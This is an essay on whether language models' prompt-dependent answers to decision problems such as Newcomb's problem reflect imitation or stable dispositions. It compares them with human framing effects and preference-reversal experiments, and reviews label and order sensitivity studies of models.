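# Human framing effects and what prompt-dependent choices show about language models

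## What is in dispute when a model's answer changes with the prompt

A large language model is a program that continues the text a user gives it, called a prompt. When the prompt describes a choice, the continuation usually contains an answer, which often depends on how the choice is described. Researchers disagree about what this dependence shows. Some take it as a sign that a model has no way of deciding and only produces the sort of text that would follow such a prompt. Others reply that people also reverse their choices when someone rewords a problem, and that nobody concludes from this that people have no way of deciding. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) raises the same question about values, namely whether a "resilient, latent value core" governs what a model writes or the output is only randomly driven language.

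A model's answer can depend heavily on how the prompt is worded. In *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, Wang and Zhang (2026) tested 82 models from 11 families on two wordings of a vote on survival, and gave each model each wording 20 times. In the first wording, anyone who chooses option A survives, and anyone who chooses option B dies if fewer than half of all people choose B. In the second, those who chose B die if more than half choose A, and everyone survives if more than half choose B. Under both wordings, Wang and Zhang asked the model to answer with one letter, as if it were a living person. The models chose B in 4.3% of trials under the first wording and in 68.8% under the second. The three Mistral models went from choosing B in 0 of 60 trials to choosing it in all 60, while the three DeepSeek models moved only from 25% to 35%.

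Wang and Zhang treat the two wordings as logically equivalent. They are not quite equivalent, because the second wording leaves the reader to infer that A is safe and does not cover an exact tie. Some models may therefore have answered a slightly different problem. Even if the two wordings describe the same facts, the percentages fit two explanations. The models may have no tendency about votes of this kind, and may be continuing a passage about danger in one way and a passage about everyone surviving in another. Or they may have a tendency that responds to whichever outcome the text emphasizes.

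### How a model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A sampling program draws one token from this distribution, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until the answer is complete. If the prompt allows only "A" or "B" as an answer, the choice depends on the probabilities of those two tokens. Many current models write out their reasoning first, so the final letter also depends on which reasoning the sampler drew.

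A setting called temperature controls how much chance affects the choice of each token. At temperature 1, the sampler uses the model's probabilities unchanged. At a temperature T between 0 and 1, it raises each probability to the power 1/T, then rescales the results to sum to one, which favours likelier tokens. At temperature 0, it always picks the likeliest token.

Wang and Zhang ran the survival vote at temperature 0.1, which raises each answer's probability to the tenth power and then rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose a model gives B a probability of 0.4 under one wording and 0.6 under another. At temperature 1, it answers B in about 40 of every 100 runs under the first wording and 60 under the second. At temperature 0.1, those counts become about 2 and 98. A near-total reversal at low temperature can therefore come from a fairly modest shift in the underlying probabilities.

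The probabilities come from training, which has two stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token over large bodies of text, most of it written by people. After this stage, it will continue whatever kind of text it is given, such as a philosophy paper or a forum quarrel. In post-training, developers train it further to behave as an assistant, for instance by rewarding answers that human raters prefer or that succeed at a task. The dispute is partly about how much post-training adds. If it only selects among ways of writing that the model learned from human text, the model's answers to decision problems may be borrowed from that text. But post-training could also produce tendencies in the model's choices that are not found in any human text.

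### Newcomb's problem

Newcomb's problem is useful for telling these possibilities apart because it involves few facts, its wording is easy to vary, and rival decision procedures give different answers to it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, the physicist William Newcomb devised the problem and the philosopher Robert Nozick first presented it in 1969.

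An open box holds $1,000, and a closed box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take the closed box alone or take both. A predictor that is right with probability p has already guessed your choice, and put the million in the closed box only if it guessed you would take that box alone.

| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both |
|---|---|---|
| Take the closed box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
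| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Evidential decision theory recommends the act that it would be the best news to learn you had done, while causal decision theory recommends the act with the best effects. In the notation of *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (Sjölander, 2026), an evidential agent maximises E(U | A = a), the expected utility among cases in which the act is a. A causal agent maximises E(U(a)), the expected utility if something outside the situation set the act to a. The first quantity reflects every correlation between act and outcome, whereas the second reflects only what the act causes.

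For an evidential agent the two options are worth:

- closed box only: p × 1,000,000
- both boxes: (1 − p) × 1,000,000 + 1,000

Taking only the closed box has the higher expected payoff when 2p × 1,000,000 is more than 1,001,000. This means the predictor's accuracy, p, must be above 0.5005, which is barely better than a coin toss. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, derives the same figure and notes that it changes with the payoffs. In general, with K dollars in the open box and M possible in the closed one, the threshold is 1/2 + K/(2M). Raising the amount in the open box to 500,000 dollars raises the threshold to 0.75.

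A causal agent reasons that the money is already in place, so nothing it does now changes q, its probability that the closed box is full. Taking the closed box alone is worth q × 1,000,000 dollars, and taking both boxes is worth 1,000 dollars more, whatever q is and however accurate the predictor. If the open box held 500,000 dollars, taking both would be worth 500,000 dollars more.

If the predictor is right 70% of the time and the open box holds 1,000 dollars, an evidential agent expects 700,000 dollars from taking one box and 301,000 from taking both, so it takes one. If the open box holds 500,000 dollars, the same agent expects 800,000 from taking both, so it takes both. A causal agent takes both boxes in either case. Changing the amount in the open box should therefore change the evidential agent's choice but not the causal agent's, and if a model's answer changed with this edit, that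 would be some evidence that it was following a decision procedure.

Philosophers have argued over the right answer to Newcomb's problem for fifty-seven years. Neal thinks one should take both boxes in any realistic version, while defenders of one-boxing point out that one-boxers end up richer. Whichever side is right, each theory bases its answer on certain facts about the problem, and the wording is not one of them.

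### Dispositions, imitation and personas

From here on, a *disposition* means a stable tendency, produced by training, to choose in a certain way given the facts of a decision problem. It need not be absolute. A model that takes one box in 80% of runs, across many descriptions of the same facts, has a disposition to one-box. The literature already uses the word. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, for example, discusses whether a rational person should cultivate a disposition to one-box before meeting the predictor, even if one-boxing is irrational when the time comes to choose.

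*Imitation* means producing the continuation that the prompt makes likely in human text, with no tendency of the model's own about the problem described. An imitating model does tend to write what people would write next, but this tendency is about text, and it involves predictors and boxes only as things the text mentions.

A shared disposition and an answer learned from one community's writing can look identical in a single response. In June 2025 the blogger jacktlab, in *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing*, asked several models, "Would you one-box or two-box in Newcomb's problem?", and every major one favoured one box. That might reflect a shared disposition, but a commenter on the forum LessWrong, where the post also appeared, suggested that the models had learned the forum's usual answer along with its vocabulary. Some of the models had called the predictor "Omega" and framed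 the problem as a contest between "CDT" and "EDT", as people do on LessWrong, where most who discuss the problem favour one box. jacktlab proposed putting similar problems in less familiar language to see whether the reasoning stayed the same. This is the right sort of test because the vocabulary would no longer be associated with the answer.

Training can also shift these answers directly. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL*, a research note on LessWrong, describes an experiment in which researchers trained Kimi K2.6 on prisoner's dilemmas against copies of itself. In these games, each player scores more by defecting whatever the other does, but two copies that both cooperate score more than two that both defect. The training reinforced runs that outscored their group, so it favoured defection. The researchers sampled one decision theory benchmark question about a thousand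 times before training and again after. The share of answers siding with causal decision theory rose from 11.8% to 25.4%. The human text available to imitate did not change in between, so imitation cannot explain the rise by itself, unless the training changed which kind of writer the model imitates.

The same model's answers still depended heavily on the question. After training, it answered yes in 18 of 20 runs when the experimenters asked whether cooperating with one's twin is irrational. When they asked whether LessWrong recommends irrational behaviour in that game, it answered yes in 0 of 20 runs, although the forum's users largely recommend cooperating. The second question brings in a community and its reputation, so it is not a strict rewording of the first. Still, one model can evidently have both a tendency that comes from training and a strong dependence on the prompt.

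A *persona* is the character that a model's output expresses. Post-training gives most models a default one, the helpful assistant, and a prompt can set another. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) includes one instruction to answer Newcomb-like questions as someone who values trust in predictive systems and takes one box, and another to answer as someone who prefers guaranteed outcomes and takes both. A model that follows both instructions will give opposite answers to the same problem depending on the prompt, but it would be odd to count this as instability, since the model is answering as each prompt instructs.

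### Surface changes, reframings and structural changes

Whether a changed answer is a fault depends on what changed in the prompt.

A *surface change* alters a prompt without changing its facts, emphasis or tone. Examples include typos, new option labels and a new order of options. These changes should not affect a model's decisions, but sometimes they have a large effect. In *Robustness of large language*, replacing "Case 1" and "Case 2" with labels such as "(A)" and "(B)" changed a model's decisions, often to the opposite.

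A reframing changes how the text presents the options and outcomes but not the options and outcomes themselves. In Newcomb's problem, a prompt might describe taking the closed box alone as giving up a sure thousand dollars, or describe taking both boxes as putting a million at risk. Psychologists call a systematic shift in choices between two such descriptions a *framing effect*. *Framing Matters* (2026) argues that work on language models tends to confuse framing with persuasion or with changes in the facts. That criticism is fair, because a framing effect is interesting only if the reader has nothing new to weigh, and an added argument for one option is something new.

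A *structural change* alters payoffs, probabilities or causal facts. Examples include putting 500,000 dollars in the open box, or having the predictor fill the boxes after you choose, which gives even a causal agent a reason to take only one box. A decision procedure should change its answer when the new inputs favor a different choice, and a model that never responds to any change has not shown that it is deciding.

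*Every major LLM is a 1 box smoking thirder*, a LessWrong post of early 2026, reports an informal test of this kind. After seven models gave one-boxing answers, the author asked whether they would change if the closed box could hold only 1,001 dollars. One-boxing then has the higher expected value only if the predictor is right more than about 99.95% of the time, so an evidential agent facing a 99% accurate predictor should switch to both boxes. Only DeepSeek and Kimi switched. DeepSeek and Grok calculated nearly the same expected values, about 990 dollars for one box and 1,010 for both, but drew opposite conclusions. The evidence is thin because the author ran no large sample and most of the models could see their earlier answer, which may have encouraged them to stick to it.

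It can be hard to tell an edit that changes only the wording of a problem from one that changes its facts. Neal discusses a story in which a contestant is a philosophy graduate student, and the predictor has asked her only whether she is one. If she knows that such students nearly always take both boxes, she can work out that the closed box is empty, and she no longer faces Newcomb's problem. A prompt writer who adds a biographical detail to vary the wording can change the facts without noticing. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) sets a stricter standard for variants of one question, which must keep the task, the inserted content, the answer format, the level of reasoning and the scoring the same.

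### Variation from the sampler and variation from the prompt

Sampling makes answers vary even when the prompt stays fixed. *Do LLMs Have Values?* found that GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 varied in their answers to repeated identical queries when predicting the emoji in a tweet, though both were consistent on mathematics. *Prompt variance* is the change in a model's answers when the prompt changes, measured over repeated samples, so it does not include this variation. A model whose answers vary under a fixed prompt can still have a disposition, since it may consistently favour one answer by giving it seven times in ten and the other three times.

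Let q(w) be the share of runs in which a model chooses B under wording w. The total variance of its choices is the average over wordings of q(w) × (1 − q(w)), which comes from the sampler, plus the variance of q(w) across wordings, which comes from the prompt. For the Mistral models in the survival vote, q(w) was 0 under one wording and 1 under the other, so the sampler contributed nothing. If q(w) were one half under both wordings, the prompt would contribute nothing, but someone who ran each wording once would still see two different answers half the time. With 20 runs per wording, a gap of 60 percentage points or more between the two shares would then appear in fewer than one in a thousand experiments.

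Several groups measure the two parts this way. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) uses 10 samples of one wording to measure the sampler's part, then 30 wordings at temperature 0 to measure the prompt's part. *Brittlebench* (2026) notes that the sampler's part vanishes at temperature 0 but can be counted in the prompt's part at higher temperatures, which makes the figure for the prompt only an upper bound. A drawback of temperature 0 is that a fall in an answer's probability from 0.51 to 0.49 shows up as a complete reversal. The size of each part also depends on what is measured. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026), prompts accounted for 36% of the variance in the originality of the output. They accounted for 4% of the variance in the number of ideas, while repeated sampling of the same model accounted for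 34%.

Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, gave six models risky choices based on the well-known problem in which a programme is described as saving 200 of 600 people or letting 400 die. They ran every version 30 times at temperature 1, shuffled the position of the options, wrote two paraphrases that kept the gain or loss wording, and added a mirrored version that switched it. The repeated runs measure variation from sampling, the paraphrases measure the effect of exact wording, and the mirrored version measures the effect of the frame. When the models saw only the scenario, loss wording lowered the share of safe choices by 27 to 79 percentage points, which is too much for one stray sample to explain.

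### The inference in premises

The argument from changing answers to imitation can now be put in order.

1. The model's choices change with the wording of a problem while the facts stay the same.
2. A system with a decision procedure would not change its choices in this way.
3. Therefore the model has no decision procedure, and is imitating.

The premises support at most the conclusion that the model has no decision procedure. Inferring imitation from this requires the further assumption that nothing else could produce the changes, but misreading or a bias towards whichever option comes first could also produce them.

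Premise 1 can be tested by measurement. It holds for many models and problems, provided the experimenter took repeated samples and kept the facts fixed.

The argument depends mainly on premise 2. The premise is appealing because in the formal theories, p, K and M determine what an evidential agent does in Newcomb's problem, and the formula has no variable for wording. But the premise applies to any system with a decision procedure, including people, and human framing effects count directly against it. People choose differently when the same options are described differently, yet psychologists and economists still credit them with decision procedures. The *human-comparison objection* is that if such changes do not show that people lack a decision procedure, they cannot by themselves show that a model lacks one.

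## How people reverse their choices when a problem is reworded

The human-comparison objection depends on how people respond when a problem is reworded, which psychologists have measured for more than fifty years. Their best-known example is the Asian disease problem, from Tversky and Kahneman's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). In short classroom questionnaires, students at Stanford University and the University of British Columbia read that the United States expected an unusual disease to kill 600 people, and chose between two programmes for fighting it. One group read descriptions of the results in terms of lives saved, and a separate group read descriptions in terms of lives lost.

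| Wording | Sure programme | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved (152 students) | 200 people are saved: 72% chose it | 1/3 chance that all 600 are saved, 2/3 chance that none are: 28% |
| Lives lost (155 students) | 400 people die: 22% chose it | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that all 600 do: 78% |

Under both wordings, the sure programme leaves 200 people alive and 400 dead, and the gamble has a one-in-three chance of leaving all 600 alive. The expected number of survivors is 200 for both programmes. But 72% of students chose the sure programme when they read about lives saved, and only 22% did when they read about lives lost. This 50-percentage-point gap is about ten times its standard error, so chance differences between the groups cannot plausibly explain it. Tversky and Kahneman saw the same reversal in other groups, including university faculty and physicians.

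### How one rule produces both choices

Expected utility theory, the standard account of choice under risk, cannot explain this result. It values an option by multiplying each outcome's utility by its probability and adding up the products. The same numbers of people live and die under both wordings, so someone who follows the theory must rank the programmes the same way each time.

Kahneman and Tversky had published an alternative, prospect theory, in 1979. It divides a choice into two phases. People first frame the problem, which includes settling on a reference point that counts as zero. They then evaluate each option by its gains and losses from that point. A value function describes how much a gain or loss of a given size matters to the person. The function is concave for gains, so the difference between gaining $10 and $20 matters more than the difference between gaining $110 and $120.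 It is convex for losses, so each additional dollar lost also matters less than the one before. It is steeper for losses than for gains, so losing a sum matters more than gaining the same sum.

A simple formula with this shape is v(x) = x^0.88 for a gain of x and v(−x) = −λ × x^0.88 for a loss of x, where λ is above 1, so losses count for more than equal gains. The exponent 0.88 is commonly used. For simplicity, the example assumes that people weight each outcome by its stated probability.

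The lives-saved wording invites readers to treat 600 deaths as the reference point, so every survivor is a gain:

- sure programme: 200^0.88 ≈ 105.9
- gamble: 1/3 × 600^0.88 ≈ 92.8

The sure programme has the higher value. The lives-lost wording invites readers to treat no deaths as the reference point, so every death is a loss. Leaving out λ, which multiplies both losses equally, the losses weigh:

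- sure programme: 400^0.88 ≈ 194.9
- gamble: 2/3 × 600^0.88 ≈ 185.6

Now the gamble is better, because its loss weighs less than the sure programme's. Both calculations use the same formula and parameters, and only the reference point differs. The same rule therefore ranks the sure programme first under one wording and the gamble first under the other.

The result holds for any exponent a below 1. The sure gain is worth 3^(1 − a) times as much as the gamble over gains, and the sure loss weighs 1.5^(1 − a) times as much as the gamble over losses, so both ratios are above 1. At a = 1 both ratios equal 1, so the chooser is indifferent under either wording and this source of framing effects disappears.

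According to the formula, rewording the problem changes a person's choice only when the options are close in value. Suppose the sure programme saved a number of people other than 200, while the gamble stayed the same. Under the lives-saved wording, the formula gives the sure programme a higher value than the gamble if it saves more than about 172 people. Under the lives-lost wording, the sure programme must save more than about 221. The wording therefore changes the choice only when the number saved is between those two figures.

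The formula describes people's choices only roughly. If everyone followed it, all students would choose the sure programme under one wording and the gamble under the other, but about a quarter of each group chose the opposite. Tversky and Kahneman acknowledge that an S-shaped value function does not describe everyone. The formula also makes the sure gain 14% better than the gamble but the sure loss only 5% worse, although the two majorities were about the same size. The full theory can narrow the gap between 14% and 5% because it replaces probabilities with decision weights, and Tversky and Kahneman think people give moderate and high probabilities too little weight. For instance, if people treated the 2/3 chance of 600 deaths as 0.6, the formula would value the gamble's loss at about 167 instead of 185.6, making the sure loss 17% worse than the gamble.

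### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

A decade earlier, psychologists had found that people's preferences can also depend on how they are asked to express them. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, built pairs of bets with equal or nearly equal expected values. In one pair, the high-probability bet had a 99% chance to win $4 and a 1% chance to lose $1, for an expected value of $3.95. The high-payoff bet had a 33% chance to win $16 and a 67% chance to lose $2, for an expected value of $3.94.

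In their first experiment, 173 male undergraduates chose the bet they would rather play from each pair. After about an hour of other work, they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell each. They had chosen the high-probability bet about half the time, but in 83% of those cases they put a higher price on the high-payoff bet. When they had chosen the high-payoff bet, they priced the high-probability bet higher only 6% of the time.

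| Experiment | People analysed | Price and stakes | Chose high-probability bet, priced the other higher | Chose high-payoff bet, priced the other higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, 1971 | 173 | Selling price, imaginary | 83% | 6% |
| Second, 1971 | 66 | Buying price, imaginary | 51% | 27% |
| Third, 1971 | 14 | Selling price, real play | 56% | 11% |
| Casino, bets with positive expected value | 44 | Selling price, real play | 81% | 10% |

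Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation for the pattern is that people price a bet by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting down for the odds and the possible loss, but not by enough, so they price high-payoff bets too high. When choosing between two bets, people have no such starting point and can compare the odds directly. Prices in the first experiment support this explanation, averaging $3.56 above expected value for high-payoff bets and 7 cents below it for high-probability bets. Asking for buying prices instead of selling prices lowered the prices people gave for high-payoff bets, and reversals became less common, as the explanation implies.

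Careless answers could also produce mismatches, just as a language model's answers can vary when the same prompt is sampled repeatedly. Lichtenstein and Slovic tested this with a model in which each person has one true preference across both tasks but sometimes reports the opposite, with separate error rates for choosing and pricing. No share of people truly preferring the high-probability bet fits the results. The closest possible share is one half, which would make the two mismatches equally common whatever the error rates. In the first experiment, they made up 42.5% and 3.1% of all responses. People were also not indifferent when they reversed. They rated the strength of their preference for the high-probability bet at 3.10 out of 4 when their prices contradicted it, and at 3.06 when they did not.

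In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1972) tested whether the effect would vanish among experienced gamblers with money at stake. They set up a game on the balcony of the Four Queens casino in Las Vegas, where a professional dealer ran it for ten weeks. Forty-four people finished at least one game, including seven who worked as dealers in the city. Players chose chips worth between 5 and 25 cents. The largest win was $83.50 and the largest loss was $82.75.

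Players could not gain by naming a selling price other than what a bet was worth to them. After a player named a price, a spin of a roulette wheel set an offer. If the offer was at least as high as the price, the player sold the bet for the amount offered. Otherwise, the player had to play it. The stated price therefore determined only whether the player sold the bet, not how much they received.

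The casino results were close to those of the first laboratory experiment. Players priced the high-payoff bet higher in 185 of the 229 cases where they had chosen the high-probability bet. Lichtenstein and Slovic also included bets with negative expected value, for which their explanation predicts the opposite mismatch. Someone pricing such a bet should start from the amount they could lose, and so overstate how bad the bet with the large loss is. Of the 112 times players chose that bet over its partner, they later put a better price on the partner 85 times, or 76%. The unpredicted mismatch occurred in 20% of the cases where it could have. These results count against the idea that players asked high prices to keep playing, since that habit would have made the predicted mismatch rarer. The analysis leaves out 182 of the 530 pairs of unfavourable bets, mostly because players had given one bet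 a positive price and the other a negative one.

In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979), David Grether and Charles Plott wrote that the data on preference reversals, taken at face value, suggested that no principle of optimization lies behind even the simplest human choices. Some researchers now infer something similar about language models. Grether and Plott designed their experiments "to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics", but the effect persisted. Collins and James (2015) describe it as robust to the changes Grether and Plott made in the method, and *Preference Reversals* (2010) reports that overall reversal rates changed little when incentives were introduced, both by Grether and Plott and by Lichtenstein and Slovic. Grether and Plott found that reversals were more common with incentives, although later researchers have questioned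 the measure behind that conclusion.

Repeated experience in a market reduced mismatches more than money alone did. Grether and Cox (1996), in *The preference reversal phenomenon*, had people price bets in a second-price auction, where the winner trades at the runner-up's price. After five rounds, the predicted mismatch was no longer more common than its opposite. People who priced bets individually, against a random offer like the casino's, had results similar to the auction group's in the first round but different by the fifth. The effect of the market is hard to separate from what people learned by watching its prices.

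### Group averages and individual reversals

Each student in the disease experiment saw only one wording, so the results don't show which students would have reversed their choice. If every student had a fixed answer to each version, the fall in the share choosing the sure programme from 72% to 22% means that at least 50% would switch from the sure programme to the gamble. The figure could be as high as 72% if others would switch the opposite way, and the two percentages alone cannot narrow this range. Kühberger (2023) writes in *A Systematic Review of Risky-Choice Framing Effects* that about 75% of participants showed the framing effect. But 75% is roughly the size of the majority in each group, and a student who chose the sure programme after reading about lives saved may have chosen it under either wording.

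Tversky and Kahneman described another gamble in two ways to separate groups. In the two-stage version, the game had a 75% chance of ending at once with no prize. Players who reached the second stage would receive either $30 for certain or an 80% chance of $45, and had to choose between these before the game began. In the one-stage version, people chose between a 25% chance of $30 and a 20% chance of $45. These are the same options, since 25% of 80% is 20%. Yet 74% chose the $30 option in the two-stage version, compared with 42% in the one-stage version. Tversky and Kahneman attribute the difference to people ignoring the first stage, which is the same for both options, and so treating the $30 as certain.

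Another 205 unpaid participants answered both versions and a related third question. Of these, 112 chose the $30 option in the two-stage game and 50 chose it in the one-stage game, a gap of 30 percentage points. About half of the participants, 104 people, changed their choice between versions. Eighty-three moved in the predicted direction and 21 moved the other way, so their changes partly cancel out in the average. If people had been answering at random, about as many should have moved each way. The framing effect is real in this group, but not everyone showed it, and some of those who changed their answers may not have been responding to the frame.

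Preference-reversal experiments give clearer evidence about individuals, because the same person both chooses between the bets and prices them. In the first 1971 experiment, 127 of the 173 students gave the high-payoff bet a higher price in every pair where they had chosen the other bet. In the casino, 33 players chose at least one favourable bet of each type, and 28 of them showed this predicted reversal at a higher rate than the opposite one.

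Some people change their answers once they notice the conflict, but others do not. After the third 1971 experiment, Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed the 11 participants, out of 14, who had reversed, and pressed them to make their answers agree. Six changed at least one answer after a little persuasion. Three changed only after the experimenter showed them how their answers could lose them money. Someone might, for example, price the high-payoff bet at $6 and the high-probability bet at $4, but prefer to play the second. An experimenter could sell them the first bet for $6, exchange it for the second, and buy the second back for $4. This would leave them $2 poorer with no bets, and the experimenter could start again. The last two refused to change anything. One man said he had used "two different models" for choosing and pricing, that this showed neither was really accurate, and that both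 were sound enough for betting.

Tversky and Kahneman say that people generally want their preferences not to depend on the frame, but when they notice an inconsistency, they are often unsure which preference to give up. In the disease problem, for example, it isn't obvious whether to think of the outcomes as lives saved or lives lost. Psychologists disagree about whether the reversals are irrational.

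### Direction, size and edits that leave people unmoved

Across hundreds of papers on problems like the Asian disease, people usually take fewer risks when a text describes gains and more when it describes losses. Later experiments reliably found a shift towards the gamble when the wording mentioned losses, though they did not always find opposite majorities under the two wordings. Tversky and Kahneman cite a study in which several hundred clinic patients made hypothetical choices between drug treatments and showed the same pattern, whether or not they had the condition described. Cumulative prospect theory, the 1992 revision of prospect theory, predicts that the pattern reverses when probabilities are small, so that people seek risk when they have a small chance of a gain and avoid it when they have a small chance of a loss.

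The 50-point gap in the original disease experiment is larger than average. Kühberger's 1998 meta-analysis pooled 230 effect sizes from 136 studies and found a moderate effect on average. Piñon and Gambara's *A meta-analytic review of framming effect* covered 51 studies published between 1997 and 2003, with nearly 13,500 people, and found an average effect on risky choices of d = 0.437, where d is the difference between groups in standard deviations. By a common conversion, this corresponds to about 60% choosing the sure option under one wording and 40% under the other. The same conversion gives a d of about 1.2 for the original experiment.

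The effect also survives many changes to the rest of the problem. In *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (2014), Klein, Ratliff and colleagues repeated 12 psychological studies, covering 13 effects, with 6,344 people in 36 samples. They moved the disease problem from paper to a computer screen, named the participants' own country instead of the United States, dropped the word "Asian" and translated the text where necessary. Framing was among the ten effects that replicated consistently. Across all 13 effects, results differed little between laboratory and online participants, or between participants inside and outside the United States. Klein and colleagues did not compare people who saw the word "Asian" with people who did not, so their results show that the framing effect survives such edits, but not that the edits do nothing. Kühberger similarly reports that changing the design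 and subject of the task changes the size of the effect but does not remove it.

Other ways of framing a problem work less reliably. Attribute framing describes a single feature positively or negatively, such as labelling minced beef 80% lean or 20% fat. Piñon and Gambara found a smaller average effect for this kind of framing (d = 0.260), and Kühberger cites recent work in which the effect shrank or vanished when people could try the product. Goal framing stresses either the benefits of doing something or the drawbacks of not doing it. Piñon and Gambara found an average effect of 0.444 for goal framing, but Kühberger cites several other meta-analyses that found very small and mostly insignificant effects.

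In Lichtenstein and Slovic's second experiment, people responded to different features of bets when choosing between them than when pricing them. The experiment used 49 pairs of bets, which varied in how much people could win or lose. When the high-payoff bet carried the larger possible loss, people chose the high-probability bet 73% of the time. When the high-probability bet carried the larger loss, they chose it 34% of the time. Differences in the possible loss had no corresponding effect on prices. The ratio between the two prizes correlated at 0.55 with how many people priced the high-payoff bet higher, but at −0.03 with how many chose the high-probability bet.

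Some framing effects disappear when the presentation makes the better option obvious. Tversky and Kahneman asked 150 people to make two decisions together. The first was between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of gaining $1,000, and the second was between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. The sure gain and the risky loss were chosen by 73% of people, and the risky gain and the sure loss by only 3%. Yet the rarer combination is better. It gives a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, while the popular one gives a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. With smaller sums and a chance of playing for real money, 60% of 126 people still chose the worse combination. But when Tversky and Kahneman added up the outcomes and offered each combination as a single bet, all 86 people in another group chose the better one.

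## The case that changing answers show imitation

Psychologists explain people's reversals by how people perceive gains and losses or how they arrive at a price, while sceptics about language models explain similar behaviour by how the models learn. Pretraining teaches a model to predict text, and a good predictor should change its answer whenever an edit to the prompt changes what a human author would probably write next. On this view, training should produce answers that vary with the prompt, and this variation can be explained without supposing that the model has a tendency of its own about the problem described.

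### The argument from training

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) set out an early version of this view in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*. They explain that a developer makes a chatbot from a pretrained model by putting a hidden passage before the user's first message. The passage introduces a conversation with, for example, a helpful assistant. The most likely continuation is whatever someone fitting that description would write, so the model plays that part. The part changes as the conversation adds to the description or overrides it.

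A small calculation shows why answers to decision problems should change as well. A model that predicts text well has to take into account who might have written the prompt:

P(answer | prompt) = sum over authors of P(author | prompt) × P(answer | author, prompt)

Suppose members of one forum choose one-boxing in Newcomb's problem 90% of the time, and everyone else does so 40% of the time. If a plain description of the problem has a 30% chance of coming from the forum, the model should give one-boxing a probability of 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.55. If calling the predictor "Omega" raises that chance to 80%, the probability of one-boxing rises to 0.8. The payoffs and the predictor's accuracy are the same in both prompts, but a model that gave one-boxing the same probability in both would be worse at predicting text, so pretraining would push it to tell them apart.

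Shanahan and colleagues call the characters a model can play simulacra, and they call the model together with its sampling program a simulator. They argue that a character can appear to have preferences but the simulator has none, "not even simulated versions". They write that with a chatbot "it is role-play all the way down". If they are right, it makes no sense to ask which option the model itself prefers, though one could still ask whether its characters have preferences.

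Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with a game of twenty questions. A user tells a chatbot to think of an object, asks it yes-or-no questions, then gives up and asks what the object was. If the user regenerates that last reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that also fits its earlier answers. They argue that this could not happen if the chatbot had settled on an object at the start. They add that an agent could avoid the problem by recording an object in text hidden from the user, as a model that reasons before answering could do.

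The game shows that a chatbot can answer questions without having committed itself to an object, but not that it has no disposition to name one object over another. A chatbot that named a piano in 70 of 100 regenerated replies would have a tendency to name pianos, even if it never picked one in advance. Shanahan and colleagues themselves treat stability under regeneration as informative. They write that a model that is making things up will give very different replies when sampled many times, while a model with the equivalent of a false belief stored in its weights will keep giving much the same reply.

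They limit their argument to models straight from pretraining and call the effect of further training "unclear". *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar argument to finished assistants. They argue that models learn from sources with very different values, and so acquire a skewed mixture of outlooks instead of a single perspective. Citing earlier work, they hold that post-training mostly changes style and leaves this mixture in place. But post-training can evidently change choices, even if it often doesn't. In the experiment on Kimi K2.6, training on prisoner's dilemmas more than doubled the share of answers siding with causal decision theory, which is hard to reconcile with their claim.

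### Reproducing text and having no stable answer

A model could reproduce what people have written or lack a stable answer without doing both, though sceptics tend to draw the two conclusions together. For example, a model could copy LessWrong's usual answer to Newcomb's problem and give it under every description. Another could pick whichever option was labelled "(B)", in which case it would have no stable answer to the problem but would not be reproducing anyone's opinion of it.

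The two conclusions also need different evidence. Researchers have to compare a model's answers with what people write in similar contexts to show that it reproduces text, but they can show that it has no stable answer just by sampling it repeatedly under different wordings of the same facts.

The argument from training supports the first conclusion. It predicts that a model's answer will change where a human author would probably write something else, and few authors would change their minds about a car crash because someone had relabelled the options. If a model's answers depend heavily on labels, that is evidence of instability, but it also suggests that the model imitates human authors poorly.

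### Labels, scales and the order of options

Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, gave models dilemmas about a driverless car with failed brakes that must kill one of two groups. Kazuhiro Takemoto had earlier found that most models shared people's preferences for saving humans over pets and more lives over fewer. Oh and Demberg repeated his study on Llama 2 7B with 50,000 dilemmas, then replaced the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)". With the new labels, the model nearly always chose "(B)" or gave no valid answer, and almost all of its apparent moral preferences reversed.

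Much of that reversal came from how Takemoto's program built the dilemmas. The first option spared the pets in about three-quarters of the dilemmas that set pets against humans. A model that always chose the second option would therefore seem to value humans, and one that tended to choose the first would seem to value pets, even if who died had no effect on either model's choices. Oh and Demberg rebuilt the dilemmas so that each group was equally likely to come first, then tried 16 versions of the prompt on four models. The table shows the share of answers that changed from those under the original prompt, and its last row gives the share that never changed.

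| | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels changed to "(A)" and "(B)" | 53% | 38% | 36% | 20% |
| "Case 1" and "Case 2" labels exchanged | 65% | 10% | 39% | 37% |
| Order of the two scenarios exchanged | 52% | 78% | 43% | 19% |
| Double bars added between sections | 25% | 12% | 28% | 11% |
| Same answer under all 16 prompts | 0% | 0.01% | 1.3% | 12.6% |

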